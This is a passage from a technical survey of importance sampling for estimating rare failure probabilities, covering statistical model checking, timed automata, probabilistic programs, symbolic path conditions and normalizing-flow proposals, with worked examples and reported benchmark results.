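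They estimated the probabilities that C ever reaches levels between 970 and 995 molecules, and D levels between 460 and 485. The rarest event, 995 molecules of C at once, has a probability of around $10^{-28}$. Each fit used 20 rounds of 1,000 traces. For 470 molecules of D, they estimated that the variance fell by a factor of about $10^7$, so 1,000 traces would be as accurate as ten billion plain runs. This assumes that the sample variance is close to the true variance. It may not be, because the first multipliers in the same experiment also produced a very low sample variance, which later rounds showed to be wrong.

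### Finding the first failing traces

The update can't be computed until some traces satisfy the property. A temporal-logic formula is either true or false of a trace, so this algorithm can't start from an easier threshold as the multilevel method does. For the chemical model, Jégourel and colleagues tried random multipliers until a batch of 1,000 traces contained a success, which never took more than ten batches. Random multipliers have a fair chance of favouring the right reaction when there are three commands, but a much smaller chance when hundreds of commands must all change together.

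The journal version, *Command-based importance sampling for statistical model checking* (Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards, 2016), adds simple algorithms for creating the first proposal. It also links the existence of an optimal proposal to the logical properties being checked and examines how using one multiplier per command affects that link. The paper leaves error bounds as an open challenge but describes how the fitted proposal can support a "qualitative confidence" in the result.

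In their overview, Legay and colleagues recommend either using random multipliers or choosing uniformly among the commands whose guards hold. In the three-machine model, the uniform choice makes one run in three fail. The uniform choice helps much less if failure needs a long, specific sequence of commands.

### Multipliers that ignore the state

Even the best multipliers may give a poor proposal, because each one applies in every state. This makes little difference for the three machines. Under the zero-variance distribution, a breakdown has probability 1 when one machine is broken and 0.981 when two are. The fitted multipliers give 0.994 and 0.987.

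The restriction can also remove the entire benefit. Suppose a part warms or cools by one degree in each of 20 steps, with equal probability, and cracks only if it warms in the first ten steps and cools in the last ten. This has probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Every failing trace contains ten warming steps and ten cooling steps, so the best multipliers are equal, and the best proposal under this restriction is plain Monte Carlo.

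Rewriting the model solves this problem. The engineer can split each command into two, one enabled during the first ten steps and one enabled afterwards. This leaves the Markov chain unchanged but gives four multipliers, and the optimum sets those for early cooling and late warming to zero. Every run then fails and has weight $2^{-20}$. Jégourel and colleagues point out that equivalent descriptions of a model can give proposals of different quality, and hoped to have the algorithm suggest better descriptions. With one command per transition, the family contains the zero-variance distribution, but the number of parameters again grows with the number of transitions. Choosing a useful split between these two extremes requires some idea of how the system fails.

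### High hit rates with missing failures

A proposal can make nearly every run fail and still leave out most of the failure probability. If the engineer sets the repair multiplier to zero in the three-machine model, every run fails with the same weight, 1/5151. The apparent error is then zero, but the estimate is 2% too low because it omits every failing run that includes a repair. In the ten-component example of the previous section, the same mistake would make the estimate too low by a factor of 14.

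The number of failing traces is therefore a poor measure of progress. In the chemical test with 470 molecules of D, that number fell as the proposal improved.

The fitting procedure can make failures that early batches miss even harder to find later. Instead of the smoothing described earlier, Jégourel and colleagues halve the multiplier of any command that appears in no failing trace of a batch. Suppose a plant is equally likely to fail through its pumps or its valves, and the first failing traces involve only pumps. After ten rounds of halving, the multiplier for valve breakdowns is about 1,000 times smaller than at the start. Nearly every run then fails through the pumps, and the estimate settles near half the true probability.

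In *Semantic Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking*, Hansen, Wrage and colleagues likewise consider tilting the input parameters ineffective when the failing inputs form separate regions. Jégourel and colleagues acknowledge that their error bars may be unreliable and cite the coupling method as a solution for a restricted class of models.

### Hybrid systems

Many control systems combine sudden changes, such as a sensor breaking, with quantities that vary continuously, such as pressure. Edmund Clarke and Paolo Zuliani brought importance sampling to statistical model checking of such *hybrid systems* in 2011. With Christel Baier, they then used cross-entropy to choose the proposal in *Rare-event verification for stochastic hybrid systems* (2012), for models drawn as diagrams in Simulink and its companion Stateflow, software that control engineers already use. However, there is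 no obvious family of proposals for a diagram, and Jégourel, Legay, Sedwards and others noted in a later paper on timed systems that the method provides no way to apply it to arbitrary hybrid systems.

*Adaptive Importance Sampling Based on Fault Tree Analysis* (2024) uses engineering knowledge to choose its family of proposals for systems that evolve deterministically between random jumps. A fault tree lists the smallest sets of components whose joint breakdown makes the system fail, and the smallest sets that keep it working. The method builds its proposals from these sets and fits them by cross-entropy. Its tests include a realistic system from the nuclear industry. The fault tree supplies information that command multipliers lack, but drawing it requires knowing how the system can fail.

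### Timed automata

In a timed automaton, clocks determine which actions are possible, so failure may be rare because of timing alone. *Importance Sampling for Stochastic Timed Automata* (Jegourel, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the system waits for a uniformly random time of up to a million units. It can choose the target only in the last unit, and then does so with probability 1/2. Doubling the rate of a command would not help much here.

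Their method first explores the model symbolically, treating whole ranges of clock values at once, and finds every *dead end*, a state from which failure is impossible. The simulation then excludes the delays and actions that lead to dead ends and renormalises the probabilities of the rest. In the example, it always waits until the last unit and then chooses the target, so each run has the exact weight $5 \times 10^{-7}$. In general, renormalising never lowers the probability of the remaining choices, so no weight exceeds 1 and the variance is never larger than that of plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs.

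They compared the two methods at equal computing time, one second, using the tool Uppaal. Most of their tests are scheduling problems in which each task takes between 5 and 200 time units and the rare event is that every process finishes by a deadline:

| Processes, tasks per process | Deadline | $p$ | Plain variance ÷ new variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 16 | $2.2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 2,700,000 |
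| 2, 6 | 350 | $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | 1,100 |
| 4, 3 | 300 | $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 110 |
| 2, 6 | 423 | about $10^{-5}$ | 0.9 |

The gain is very large when the deadline leaves almost no slack, because nearly every delay then makes success impossible. With a looser deadline, most early choices leave success possible but unlikely, and the method doesn't change the relative probabilities of those choices.

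In the three-machine model, the only dead end is the state with every machine working. Avoiding it reduces the number of runs needed for a 10% error from 505,000 to 9,600, but each run then lasts about 200 events instead of one. The total simulation is almost four times that of plain Monte Carlo, although the variance per run is 50 times smaller. Jegourel and colleagues suggest adding cross-entropy to the remaining discrete choices, but leave this to future work. They also say the memory needed for the symbolic exploration may be a limit.

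*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) instead handles rare timing with importance splitting, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and starts extra runs from states closer to failure. The paper derives the measure of closeness automatically from the model, including the current values of its timers.

### Models with nondeterminism

Some models leave choices unspecified when those choices depend on an attacker, a user or an unknown configuration. A scheduler is a rule that makes these choices, and the engineer wants to find the highest or lowest failure probability over all schedulers. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2015), in *Estimating Rewards & Rare Events in Nondeterministic Systems*, represent each scheduler by a seed for a random number generator. They sample many schedulers, simulate each one, discard the worse half and use the saved runs to simulate the rest further.

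If failure is rare even under the worst scheduler, most schedulers produce no failures in simulation and the algorithm can't compare them. Importance sampling increases the chance of seeing a failure under a near-optimal scheduler by a factor of about $1/p$. In a test with a computer virus, each attack infected its target with probability 0.01, and the proposal raised this to 0.5. The method's estimates followed the exact maximum and minimum infection probabilities with 10,000 simulations per round. In most cases, plain simulation would need orders of magnitude more to see a single infection.

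Legay and colleagues chose that proposal by hand and again left cross-entropy to future work. Importance sampling also doesn't help find a scheduler that is itself rare. If only one attack strategy in a trillion is dangerous, making infections more common under the sampled strategies won't help find it.

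## Importance sampling over the executions of probabilistic programs (from 2013)

A guarded-command model has a fixed list of commands, but most simulators are ordinary programs, with branches, loops and function calls, that draw random numbers as they run. Researchers call these *probabilistic programs*. Languages such as Anglican and Pyro record every random choice in a run and let the user change the distribution each choice is drawn from. Since 2013, researchers have also used a program's source code to work out how to change those distributions.

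### Random choices without fixed positions

Most of the earlier methods represent a run as a list of $d$ numbers, each with the same meaning in every run. Suppose a driving simulator first draws at random whether a pedestrian appears. If one does, it next draws the pedestrian's speed, and if not, it draws the number of cars ahead. The second random number is then a speed in some runs and a count in others, so averaging it over the failing runs gives a meaningless result.

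For a program with a few branches, the engineer can give every possible choice its own place in the list. Unused places keep their nominal distribution and multiply the weight by 1. But a loop or a recursive function can make any number of choices, so no finite list is long enough.

Wingate, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2011), in *Lightweight Implementations of Probabilistic Programming Languages Via Transformational Compilation*, instead name each random choice by its position in the execution. Le, Baydin and Wood (2017), in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, give each choice two labels. The *address* $a$ identifies the sampling statement in the source code, and the *instance* $i$ counts how many times the run has executed that statement so far. A trace is a sequence $(x_t, a_t, i_t)$ for $t = 1, \dots, T$, where the addresses and the length $T$ vary between runs.

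### The weight of a trace

At each sampling statement, the program specifies a distribution $f_{a_t}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})$, which may depend on the earlier choices. The density of a whole trace is the product of these factors. To get the failure probability, we integrate this density over the failing traces, separately for each possible sequence of addresses $s$, and add up the results:

$$p = \sum_s \int_{A_s} \prod_{t=1}^{T} f_{a_t}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})\,dx_{1:T} .$$

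Here $A_s$ is the set of failing traces with that sequence. The proposal runs the same program but draws each value from $q_{a_t,i_t}$. The values drawn so far determine which statement comes next, so the same values lead to the same addresses under both distributions. We can therefore multiply and divide by the proposal density inside each integral, and the factors match one for one:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{f_{a_t}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}{q_{a_t,i_t}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})} .$$

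Paige and Wood (2014), in *A Compilation Target for Probabilistic Programming Languages*, sample every random choice from its nominal distribution and weight runs only by how well they fit observed data, which is plain Monte Carlo when the goal is to estimate a failure probability.

### Guides that miss a branch

In some languages, the proposal is a separate program called a *guide*. The support condition then requires the guide to be able to produce every failing trace of the model. *Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2021) shows how easily a guide can violate this condition. Its example model draws a positive number $x$ from a gamma distribution and, if $x \ge 2$, also draws $y$ between 0 and 1. One of the faulty guides draws only whole numbers for $x$, and doesn't draw $y$ when $x$ is above 10.

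Suppose failure means that the model draws $y$ and gets a value below 0.1. Given the distributions of $x$ and $y$, $p = 0.406 \times 0.001 = 4.1 \times 10^{-4}$. Suppose also that the guide draws $x$ correctly but draws $y$ only if $x \ge 4$. When $x$ is between 2 and 4, the guide's traces lack the $y$ that the model draws. If the software gives these traces a weight of zero, the estimate converges to $9.2 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 77% too low, and the error bar shrinks around this value.

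Their remedy is a type system that checks the two programs before they run. The guide sends each sampled value to the model, and the model sends back the branch it takes. A *guide type* describes the permitted sequence of messages, here "a positive number, then either nothing or a number between 0 and 1". If both programs have the same type, they can produce the same set of traces. The compiler infers the types within milliseconds and can handle recursion. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) uses a related system, in which a program's type lists the distributions it samples from, so branches that sample from different distributions have different types.

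Equal support is a stricter condition than rare-failure estimation needs. The zero-variance distribution would fail the check, because it excludes every safe trace. The check also doesn't limit the variance. In the next example, a guide with the wrong continuation probability would pass but give infinite variance.

### A loop with 100 continuations

Suppose a program repeats a loop with probability 0.9 each time, and fails if it continues at least 100 times before stopping. Then $p = 0.9^{100} = 2.7 \times 10^{-5}$. If the proposal continues with probability $q$, a run with $k$ continuations has the weight $(0.9/q)^k \times 0.1/(1-q)$, so the second moment is

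$$E[Z^2] = \frac{0.01}{1-q}\sum_{k=100}^{\infty}\left(\frac{0.81}{q}\right)^{k} .$$

At $q = 0.99$ this is about 15 times $p^2$, so 1,400 runs give a 10% error, compared with 3.8 million for plain Monte Carlo. At $q = 0.81$ or below, the terms of the sum don't shrink, so the variance is infinite.

The engineer can also end each run at its 100th continuation, since the program has already failed by that point. Every failing run then has the same weight, $(0.9/q)^{100}$.

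| Continuation probability $q$ | Share of runs that fail | Runs for a 10% error, full runs | Runs for a 10% error, ended at failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ | infinite variance | $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 0.9 (nominal) | 0.003% | 3,800,000 | 3,800,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 23,000 | 17,000 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 1,400 | 170 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 5,700 | 11 |

With full runs, 0.999 is worse than 0.99 because the weight keeps changing after failure is certain. The number of extra continuations varies widely, and the final stop multiplies the weight by 100.

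A proposal fitted to a few short failing runs might lower $q$, though nobody would do so on purpose for this failure. The same problem can affect a loop that has nothing to do with failure. If the proposal continues such a loop with probability 0.5, the longest of 1,000 failing runs will have about ten continuations, but longer runs hold a third of the nominal probability, so the estimate is typically about a third too low. Leaving irrelevant loops at their nominal distribution avoids this.

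### Loops that redraw until a value is acceptable

Naderiparizi, Ścibior and colleagues (2019), in *Amortized Rejection Sampling in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, study a common kind of loop that redraws a value until it meets a condition, as when a simulator redraws a wind speed until it is positive. They prove that the variance of the weights is infinite if the squared weight of one draw, counted as zero when the program accepts the draw, averages at least 1 under the proposal. In the worked example, continuing corresponds to rejection and this average is $0.81/q$. They add that the usual estimates, which divide by the sum of the weights, can then converge to a wrong answer "without warning".

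The rejected values don't affect the rest of the run, so the weight doesn't need them. For an accepted value $z$, the correct factor is

$$\frac{f(z)}{q(z)}\cdot\frac{P_q(\text{accept})}{P_f(\text{accept})} .$$

The acceptance probabilities are usually unknown. Naderiparizi and colleagues estimate $P_q(\text{accept})$ from extra draws and $1/P_f(\text{accept})$ from the average number of nominal draws needed to get one acceptance. Both estimates are unbiased and independent of $z$, so the weighted estimator is unbiased too. The extra randomness never makes a finite variance infinite. They also found that PyProb, a system for simulators, dropped the rejected values without including the ratio of acceptance probabilities, which biased its results. The remedy doesn't apply to the loop with 100 continuations, where the number of repetitions determines failure.

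### Inference compilation

Choosing a proposal for every address by hand is impractical in a large program. Le and colleagues train a neural network to do it, which they call *inference compilation*. They run the program many times, record the random choices $x$ and the outcome $y$ of each run, and train the network to predict the choices from the outcome. The loss is

$$\mathcal L(\phi) = E_f\big[-\log q(x \mid y;\phi)\big],$$

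where $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. Up to a constant, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of choices given $y$ to the proposal, averaged over outcomes.

A recurrent network keeps a summary of the choices so far. At each sampling statement, it receives the outcome, the previous value and the current address and instance. A separate output layer for that address and instance then produces the proposal's parameters. The software adds a layer whenever a training run reaches a new address or instance, so the network can follow any branch reached in training. The trained network can propose choices for new outcomes without further fitting. Le and colleagues showed large speedups on mixture models and on reading distorted text in Captchas.

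For a rare failure, $y$ is "failed" in only a fraction $p$ of the training runs. With $p = 10^{-6}$, a million training runs have a 37% chance of containing no failures. The network then has no examples of the outcome the engineer needs a proposal for. A branch that only failing runs take may not have an output layer. In the loop above, only about 30 of a million training runs reach the 100th choice, so the layer for that choice gets very little training.

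An engineer could replace "failed" with a numerical failure score and, after training, set that score to the failure threshold. But if no training run came near the threshold, the network must extrapolate.

*Amortized Monte Carlo Integration* (Goliński, Wood and Rainforth, 2019) trains proposals for a specified target function instead of only for the distribution given the data. In principle, one sample from each of its three proposals can give an arbitrarily accurate answer. If the target function is the failure indicator, the ideal proposal is the zero-variance distribution, but learning it still requires failing runs. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) trains a network to adapt the proposal during sampling, using values of the target density and possibly its derivatives. If the target is pass/fail, these values are all zero until a run fails.

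### Path conditions

If a program's code is available, a constraint solver can find a failing input before any simulation has failed. The usual technique, *symbolic execution*, runs the program with symbols in place of numbers and collects the conditions under which it takes each path. For example, a flight monitor might call for help if the altitude is above 9,000, or if the altitude is at most 9,000 and an obstacle at position $(x, y)$ satisfies $x^2 + y^2 \le 1$. These are two *path conditions*. A run can satisfy only one of them, so their probabilities add up to $p$.

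In *Efficiently Sampling Probabilistic Programs via Program Analysis*, Chaganty, Nori and Rajamani (2013) used this technique to choose sampling distributions. Their algorithm explores every path up to a given depth and pushes conditions backwards through the program so that it can restrict each random choice before drawing it. They also bound the error from unexplored paths.

*Control-Data Separation and Logical Condition Propagation for Efficient Inference on Probabilistic Programs* (Hasuo, Oyabu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the backward step. A program draws $x$ uniformly between 0 and 20, then adds random amounts between 0 and 1 until $x$ reaches 10. On the path that adds exactly three amounts, $x$ must have started between 7 and 10. The sampler can therefore draw $x$ from that interval and multiply the weight by 3/20.

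The loop with 100 continuations becomes trivial this way. Its only failing path continues 100 times, so every run can follow that path with the exact weight $0.9^{100}$. But a search limited to 50 repetitions would find no failing path and would show only that $p$ is at most $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

### SYMPAIS

The probability of satisfying a path's conditions may still be hard to compute. An existing tool, qCoral, covers the solutions with boxes and samples only in the boxes that also contain non-solutions. The engineer must be able to compute the probability of every box, which normally requires independent inputs. The time needed to find the boxes also grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

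Luo, Filieri and Zhou (2020), in *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis*, replace the boxes with an adaptive proposal. Their method, SYMPAIS, works as follows for each path condition:

1. A constraint solver finds inputs that satisfy the condition.
2. These inputs are the starting points for 100 Markov chains, which wander through the solutions in proportion to their nominal density.
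3. In each round, the method draws five samples from a normal distribution around each chain's current position. The weights divide by the mixture of all 100 distributions.

The chains ignore the importance samples, so the mixture weights cause no bias here.

The starting points matter when the solutions form separate regions. In one test, a proposal started from a single solution still covered only one of two equally important regions after 100 rounds. Luo and colleagues therefore search for widely spread boxes that contain solutions, and choose starting points from the boxes' centres in proportion to nominal density. The proposal is then less likely to miss a region, though it still can.

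They gave every method a million samples and repeated each experiment 20 times:

| Test | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | up to 4 | qCoral was the most efficient |
| Sphere | 8 or more | SYMPAIS had up to ten times less error than qCoral |
| Torus, independent inputs | 3 | SYMPAIS had about ten times less error than qCoral |
| Torus, dependent inputs | 3 | qCoral did not apply; SYMPAIS had almost ten times less error than plain Monte Carlo |
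| Aircraft collision-avoidance network | 5 | SYMPAIS was more accurate than qCoral |
| Simple linear conditions | 5 to 25 | Similar, except for one program where qCoral was better |

A tenfold smaller error is equivalent to 100 times as many samples. However, the sphere test with eight inputs has $p \approx 4.7 \times 10^{-5}$, so plain Monte Carlo would produce about 47 failures in a million samples and have an error of only 15%. The results also depended on how the programmer wrote the condition. For example, qCoral's solver performed differently on $x^2$ and $x \times x$. SYMPAIS can't yet handle integer inputs.

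### Control flow and data

If a program has too many paths to analyse one by one, one can sample the paths as well as the data values. Schism, a tool by Hasuo and colleagues, does this at two levels. The upper level picks a *control flow*, the complete sequence of branches and loop repetitions in a run, and the lower level samples the data values along it.

Once the control flow is fixed, the program is a straight line of statements, so it is easy to push conditions backwards through it. If the conditions contradict each other, Schism excludes that flow permanently. Otherwise, it samples data along the flow, and the average weight estimates the probability that the program follows this flow and the required event occurs. The upper level then usually picks flows in proportion to these estimates, but also spends some effort on other known flows and on new ones.

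Hasuo and colleagues compared Schism with two samplers in Anglican on programs that keep only runs meeting a rare condition. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the samples and the exact answer after 60 seconds. Each condition's probability follows from its program.

| Program | Probability of the condition | Schism | Anglican, Markov chain | Anglican, sequential Monte Carlo |
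|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving loop, at least 10 rounds | 0.002 | 0.079 | 0.86 | 0.096 |
| Halving loop, at least 20 rounds | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.11 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Poisson count of at least 30 | $3 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.048 | no samples | no samples |
| At least 5 loop repetitions | 0.03 | 0.040 | 0.00015 | 0.0005 |

Schism is much better when the condition is rare, because it can rule out the short control flows by logic and move on to longer ones. When the condition is common, the extra work makes it less accurate. In another program, one branch requires a standard normal variable to exceed 5. This is possible, so Schism can't rule out the branch and wastes effort on it. Its divergence was 0.22, compared with less than 0.001 for both Anglican samplers.

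These experiments measure how well the samples match the distribution given the rare event, not how well a method estimates $p$. Adding up the estimated probabilities of all the flows would give $p$, but any flow the search hasn't found would count as zero. Hasuo and colleagues prove convergence only for a finite number of flows. *Rethinking Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) also splits a program into parts that each make a fixed set of choices and automatically builds a separate guide for each part.

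### Certified intervals

A solver can also prove that certain inputs are safe, which sampling cannot do. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) presents DiSE, a tool that combines such proofs with sampling. It divides the inputs into regions along the program's branch conditions and tries to prove that every input in a region gives the same result. It samples within the remaining regions and chooses each next step by its expected gain per unit of computation. The half-width of the final interval is the statistical uncertainty in the sampled regions plus the total probability of the regions that the tool has neither sampled nor resolved.

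In the DiSE example, one call to the solver proves that a monitor is always safe for inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of the nominal probability. DiSE then samples only inputs above 50, where each run is 176 times as informative.

Proof can save far more runs when the required probability is tiny. To show with 95% confidence that a failure probability is at most $10^{-9}$, an engineer needs about three billion runs without a failure. If a solver has proved safety for all inputs outside a region of probability $10^{-6}$, 3,000 runs without a failure inside that region are enough.

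On 126 programs from a software-verification competition, DiSE gave exact answers for 59, and its median half-width was 0.003, compared with 0.043 for exhaustive symbolic analysis. But plain Monte Carlo had a median half-width of 0.0005 and beat DiSE on 62 programs.

In this framework, importance sampling can replace parts of the calculation, for example by estimating the probability of an awkwardly shaped region. The intervals remain valid if the estimate has an error bound that holds no matter when the engineer stops sampling. Such bounds exist when the weights are bounded, as they are with a defensive mixture. None of the experiments used this option.

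### Path explosion, loops and learned components

The number of paths through a program can double with every branch. A simulation with 1,000 time steps and one two-way branch per step has up to $2^{1000}$ paths, or about $10^{301}$. Sampling avoids listing every path, but the sampler still has to find the ones that fail. Logical reasoning helps only if it can rule out most of the paths that don't fail, and in many simulators most paths are possible but unlikely to lead to failure.

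Loops and common language features already cause current tools to fail on small programs. Ray and Thakkar started with 601 programs. They dropped 86 that had no random inputs and lost another 389 for technical reasons: 158 used features such as pointers or floating-point numbers, 84 caused errors during analysis, and 147 had loops that made the analysis time out. The 126 programs in their results are about a quarter of the 515 with random inputs.

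Loops also weaken analyses that don't list paths. *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs With User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops* (2025) finds which random choices depend on one another, to reduce the variance when fitting a guide. The variance fell by a factor of about 1,800 for a hidden Markov model written without a loop, but by a factor of only 3.6 when the same model used a loop.

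Neural networks inside a simulator cause both kinds of difficulty. In a common design, each neuron outputs zero if its input is negative, so it acts as a branch. The collision-avoidance network in the SYMPAIS tests had one hidden layer of five neurons, giving 32 possible combinations of branches. A network with 1,000 neurons of this kind has up to $2^{1000}$ combinations. Each neuron usually depends on all the inputs, so the solver can't split the branch conditions into smaller independent problems.

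The trace weights still work in such a program because they depend only on the densities of the random choices, not on the code between them. An engineer can change the distribution of a pedestrian's speed and compute the exact weight, even if a network with millions of parameters determines how the car responds. But the code is then little help in deciding which speeds to make more common, so the engineer has to learn that from simulation runs.

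## Neural networks as proposals (from 2018)

When an engineer has to learn the proposal from simulation runs, a neural network can represent far more shapes than the families in earlier sections. *Neural Importance Sampling* (2018), a computer-graphics paper, trained networks to choose the light paths a renderer traces. It used *normalizing flows*, invertible networks that researchers later adopted for rare failures.

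### An invertible network with an exact density

A flow draws $u$ from a simple distribution, usually a standard normal, and outputs $x = T(u)$, where $T$ is an invertible function. Wherever $T$ stretches space, the density falls in proportion:

$$g(x) = \frac{\varphi(u)}{|\det J_T(u)|}, \qquad u = T^{-1}(x).$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of $u$, and $J_T$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $T$. With one input, $T(u) = 5 + 0.2u$ gives a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.2.

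The determinant takes a long time to compute for a general network with many inputs. A common design, the *coupling layer*, avoids this by leaving half of the inputs unchanged and using them to shift and scale the other half:

$$x_1 = u_1, \qquad x_2 = t(u_1) + e^{s(u_1)}\,u_2 .$$

The functions $s$ and $t$ can be arbitrary neural networks, because computing the inverse $u_2 = (x_2 - t(x_1))\,e^{-s(x_1)}$ only requires evaluating them. The log determinant is the sum of the outputs of $s$. The next layer swaps the two halves, and the log determinants of the layers add up. With two inputs, a single layer with $t(u_1) = 5 + 0.05\,u_1^2$ bends a normal proposal along a curved failure boundary.

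The density $g$ must be exact because the weights $f/g$ depend on it. If the software overstates $g$ by 20% at every failure, the estimate is 17% too low, however many samples the engineer draws.

### What other generative models would need

*Neural Importance Sampling* points out that most deep generative models cannot provide this density exactly or quickly. The recurrent networks of inference compilation can, because they draw each choice from an explicit distribution. But a generator that turns 100 random numbers into 10,000 output values covers only a lower-dimensional surface in the output space, so it has no density there.

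Diffusion models are an intermediate case. They start from pure noise and remove it in many small random steps. The density of the final output $x$ is an integral over all the intermediate versions $v$, which is hard to compute. Such a model can still serve as a proposal if the joint density $g(x,v)$ is available and the engineer chooses a conditional density $r(v \mid x)$, such as that of the process that adds noise. The weight is then

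$$w = \frac{f(x)\,r(v \mid x)}{g(x,v)} .$$

Averaging over $v$ gives $f/g$ again, so the estimator stays unbiased, but any mismatch between $r$ and the model's true conditional distribution adds variance, which can build up over hundreds of steps.

In *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Subedi, Reichelt and Williams (2026) start with a diffusion model that already stands in for an expensive simulator and guide a population of weighted samples towards the rare event. On a climate emulator, they accurately estimated probabilities between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-5}$, with net speed-ups of 9 to 1,413 times over plain Monte Carlo. These are probabilities under the emulator, so any error in its tails carries over to the estimates.

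### Training objectives

Let $g$ be the flow's density, $\theta$ the network's parameters, and $R(x) = g^*(x)/g(x)$ the ratio of the zero-variance density to the flow's. Training can minimise any of three divergences, whose gradients differ only in how they weight each sample from $g$:

| Objective | Gradient with respect to $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| Reverse divergence, $D(g\|g^*)$ | $-E_g[\log R(X)\,\nabla\log g(X)]$ |
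| Forward divergence, $D(g^*\|g)$ | $-E_g[R(X)\,\nabla\log g(X)]$ |
| Chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(g^*\|g)$ | $-E_g[R(X)^2\,\nabla\log g(X)]$ |

The proposal can be trained even though the $p$ inside $R$ is unknown. In the forward and chi-squared gradients, $p$ only changes the scale, and common optimisers cancel this scaling. In the reverse gradient, it adds a constant to $\log R$, and the constant's contribution to the gradient averages to zero.

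The cross-entropy method minimises the forward divergence. Passing runs have $R = 0$, so a batch without failures gives no gradient. With the reverse divergence, passing runs can also contribute to the gradient, once a smooth function replaces the failure indicator.

The chi-squared divergence divided by $n$ is the estimator's relative variance, but squaring the ratios makes the divergence's gradient noisy. If $\log R$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then 1,000 samples weighted by $R$ are equivalent to about 370 equally weighted ones, while 1,000 weighted by $R^2$ are equivalent to only about 18. In the rendering tests of *Neural Importance Sampling*, the chi-squared objective produced fewer outliers than the forward divergence but slightly worse results on average.

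*Accelerating HEP simulations with Neural Importance Sampling* (2024), a particle-physics paper, notes that losses other than the variance often work well but have no guarantee for importance sampling. The forward divergence led to infinite variance in the earlier cross-entropy example, and Lorek and colleagues show that the reverse divergence can too.

### A target with two failure regions

The earlier example with failures above 4 and below $-4.04$ shows how the objectives treat a missing region. The lower region holds 46% of the failure probability. Suppose the proposal has exactly the right shape inside each region but may put the wrong share of its samples in the lower one:

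| Share in lower region | Reverse | Forward | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.60 | 2.5 | 209 |
| 0 | 0.61 | infinite | infinite |

The reverse divergence barely penalises the loss of a region. Even if the missing region held 99% of the failure probability, the penalty would be only $\log 100$, or 4.6. Flows are also prone to settle on one region because they transform a single connected cloud of points continuously. A flow that covers two separate regions must therefore leave a thin bridge of samples between them. The reverse divergence penalises that bridge heavily because the target density there is zero or close to it.

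*Learning Interpolations between Boltzmann Densities* (2023) shows this collapse in a flow trained on four equal normal distributions at the corners of a square. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (2023) reports the same tendency in physics, where the reverse divergence is standard because it needs no samples from the target.

Training has to estimate the infinite forward penalty from samples, which weakens its protection. If the flow puts 0.1% of its samples in the lower region, 90% of 100-sample batches contain none from there. Those batches lack 46% of the forward gradient's total weight and 99.9% of the chi-squared gradient's. Each sample from the lower region has a weight of 458 in the forward gradient and about 209,000 in the chi-squared gradient. If the flow never reaches the lower region, that region contributes nothing to any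 of the three gradient estimates.

### Training before anything fails

*Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains why the reverse divergence cannot use the failure indicator directly. If any sample in a batch passes, the loss contains $\log 0$. If every sample fails, the indicator is constant, and the loss pulls the flow back towards the nominal distribution.

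They replace the failure set with a series of easier levels $z_1 < \dots < z_M = z$ and soften each one. With $h$ as the failure score, the target at level $m$ is

$$g_m(x) \propto f(x)\,\exp\!\big(\min\{\tau\,(h(x) - z_m),\,0\}\big).$$

A run that misses the level by one unit of score has its density multiplied by $e^{-\tau}$. The first level should be easy enough for about 10% of nominal runs to reach. At each new level, the method freezes the layers it has already trained and adds new ones that start close to the identity function, so many samples already lie near the next target. The loss includes the failure score of each sample, so ordinary backpropagation requires the simulator's gradient.

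With $M$ levels, $E$ passes per level and $N$ runs per pass, the method uses $MEN$ simulator runs for training, plus those for the final samples. Gao and colleagues report that it was more accurate than six other methods on ten test cases and used fewer runs. They also tried the forward divergence, which did much worse.

Another way to start training is *tempering*, which raises the whole target to the power $1/\gamma$ and lowers $\gamma$ to 1 as training proceeds. This turns a standard normal density into one with variance $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 20$, a failure at five standard deviations has a probability of 13%. Helal and Elvira start from $\gamma = 20$ and combine tempering with a smooth indicator whose threshold gradually moves to the true one.

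### When training pays for itself

Plain Monte Carlo needs about $100/p$ runs to estimate a failure probability $p$ with 10% error. A flow that uses $B$ runs for training therefore saves runs only if $p$ is below about $100/B$, even if its final estimate needs very few samples. This threshold is about 0.0014 for 72,000 training runs and 0.0001 for a million.

### Searching in a flow's latent space

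In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) train a flow on the outcomes of ordinary simulations, such as an aircraft's final pitch and altitude. They then search for failures in the flow's *latent space*, the space of $u$, where the nominal distribution is standard normal. The engineer specifies some failure points by hand or takes them from the training data. The method maps these points to latent space, encloses them in the smallest ellipsoid that contains them all and uses the distance to it as the failure score for the cross-entropy method. The search needs no further simulator runs, because a sample counts as a failure if it lies inside the ellipsoid.

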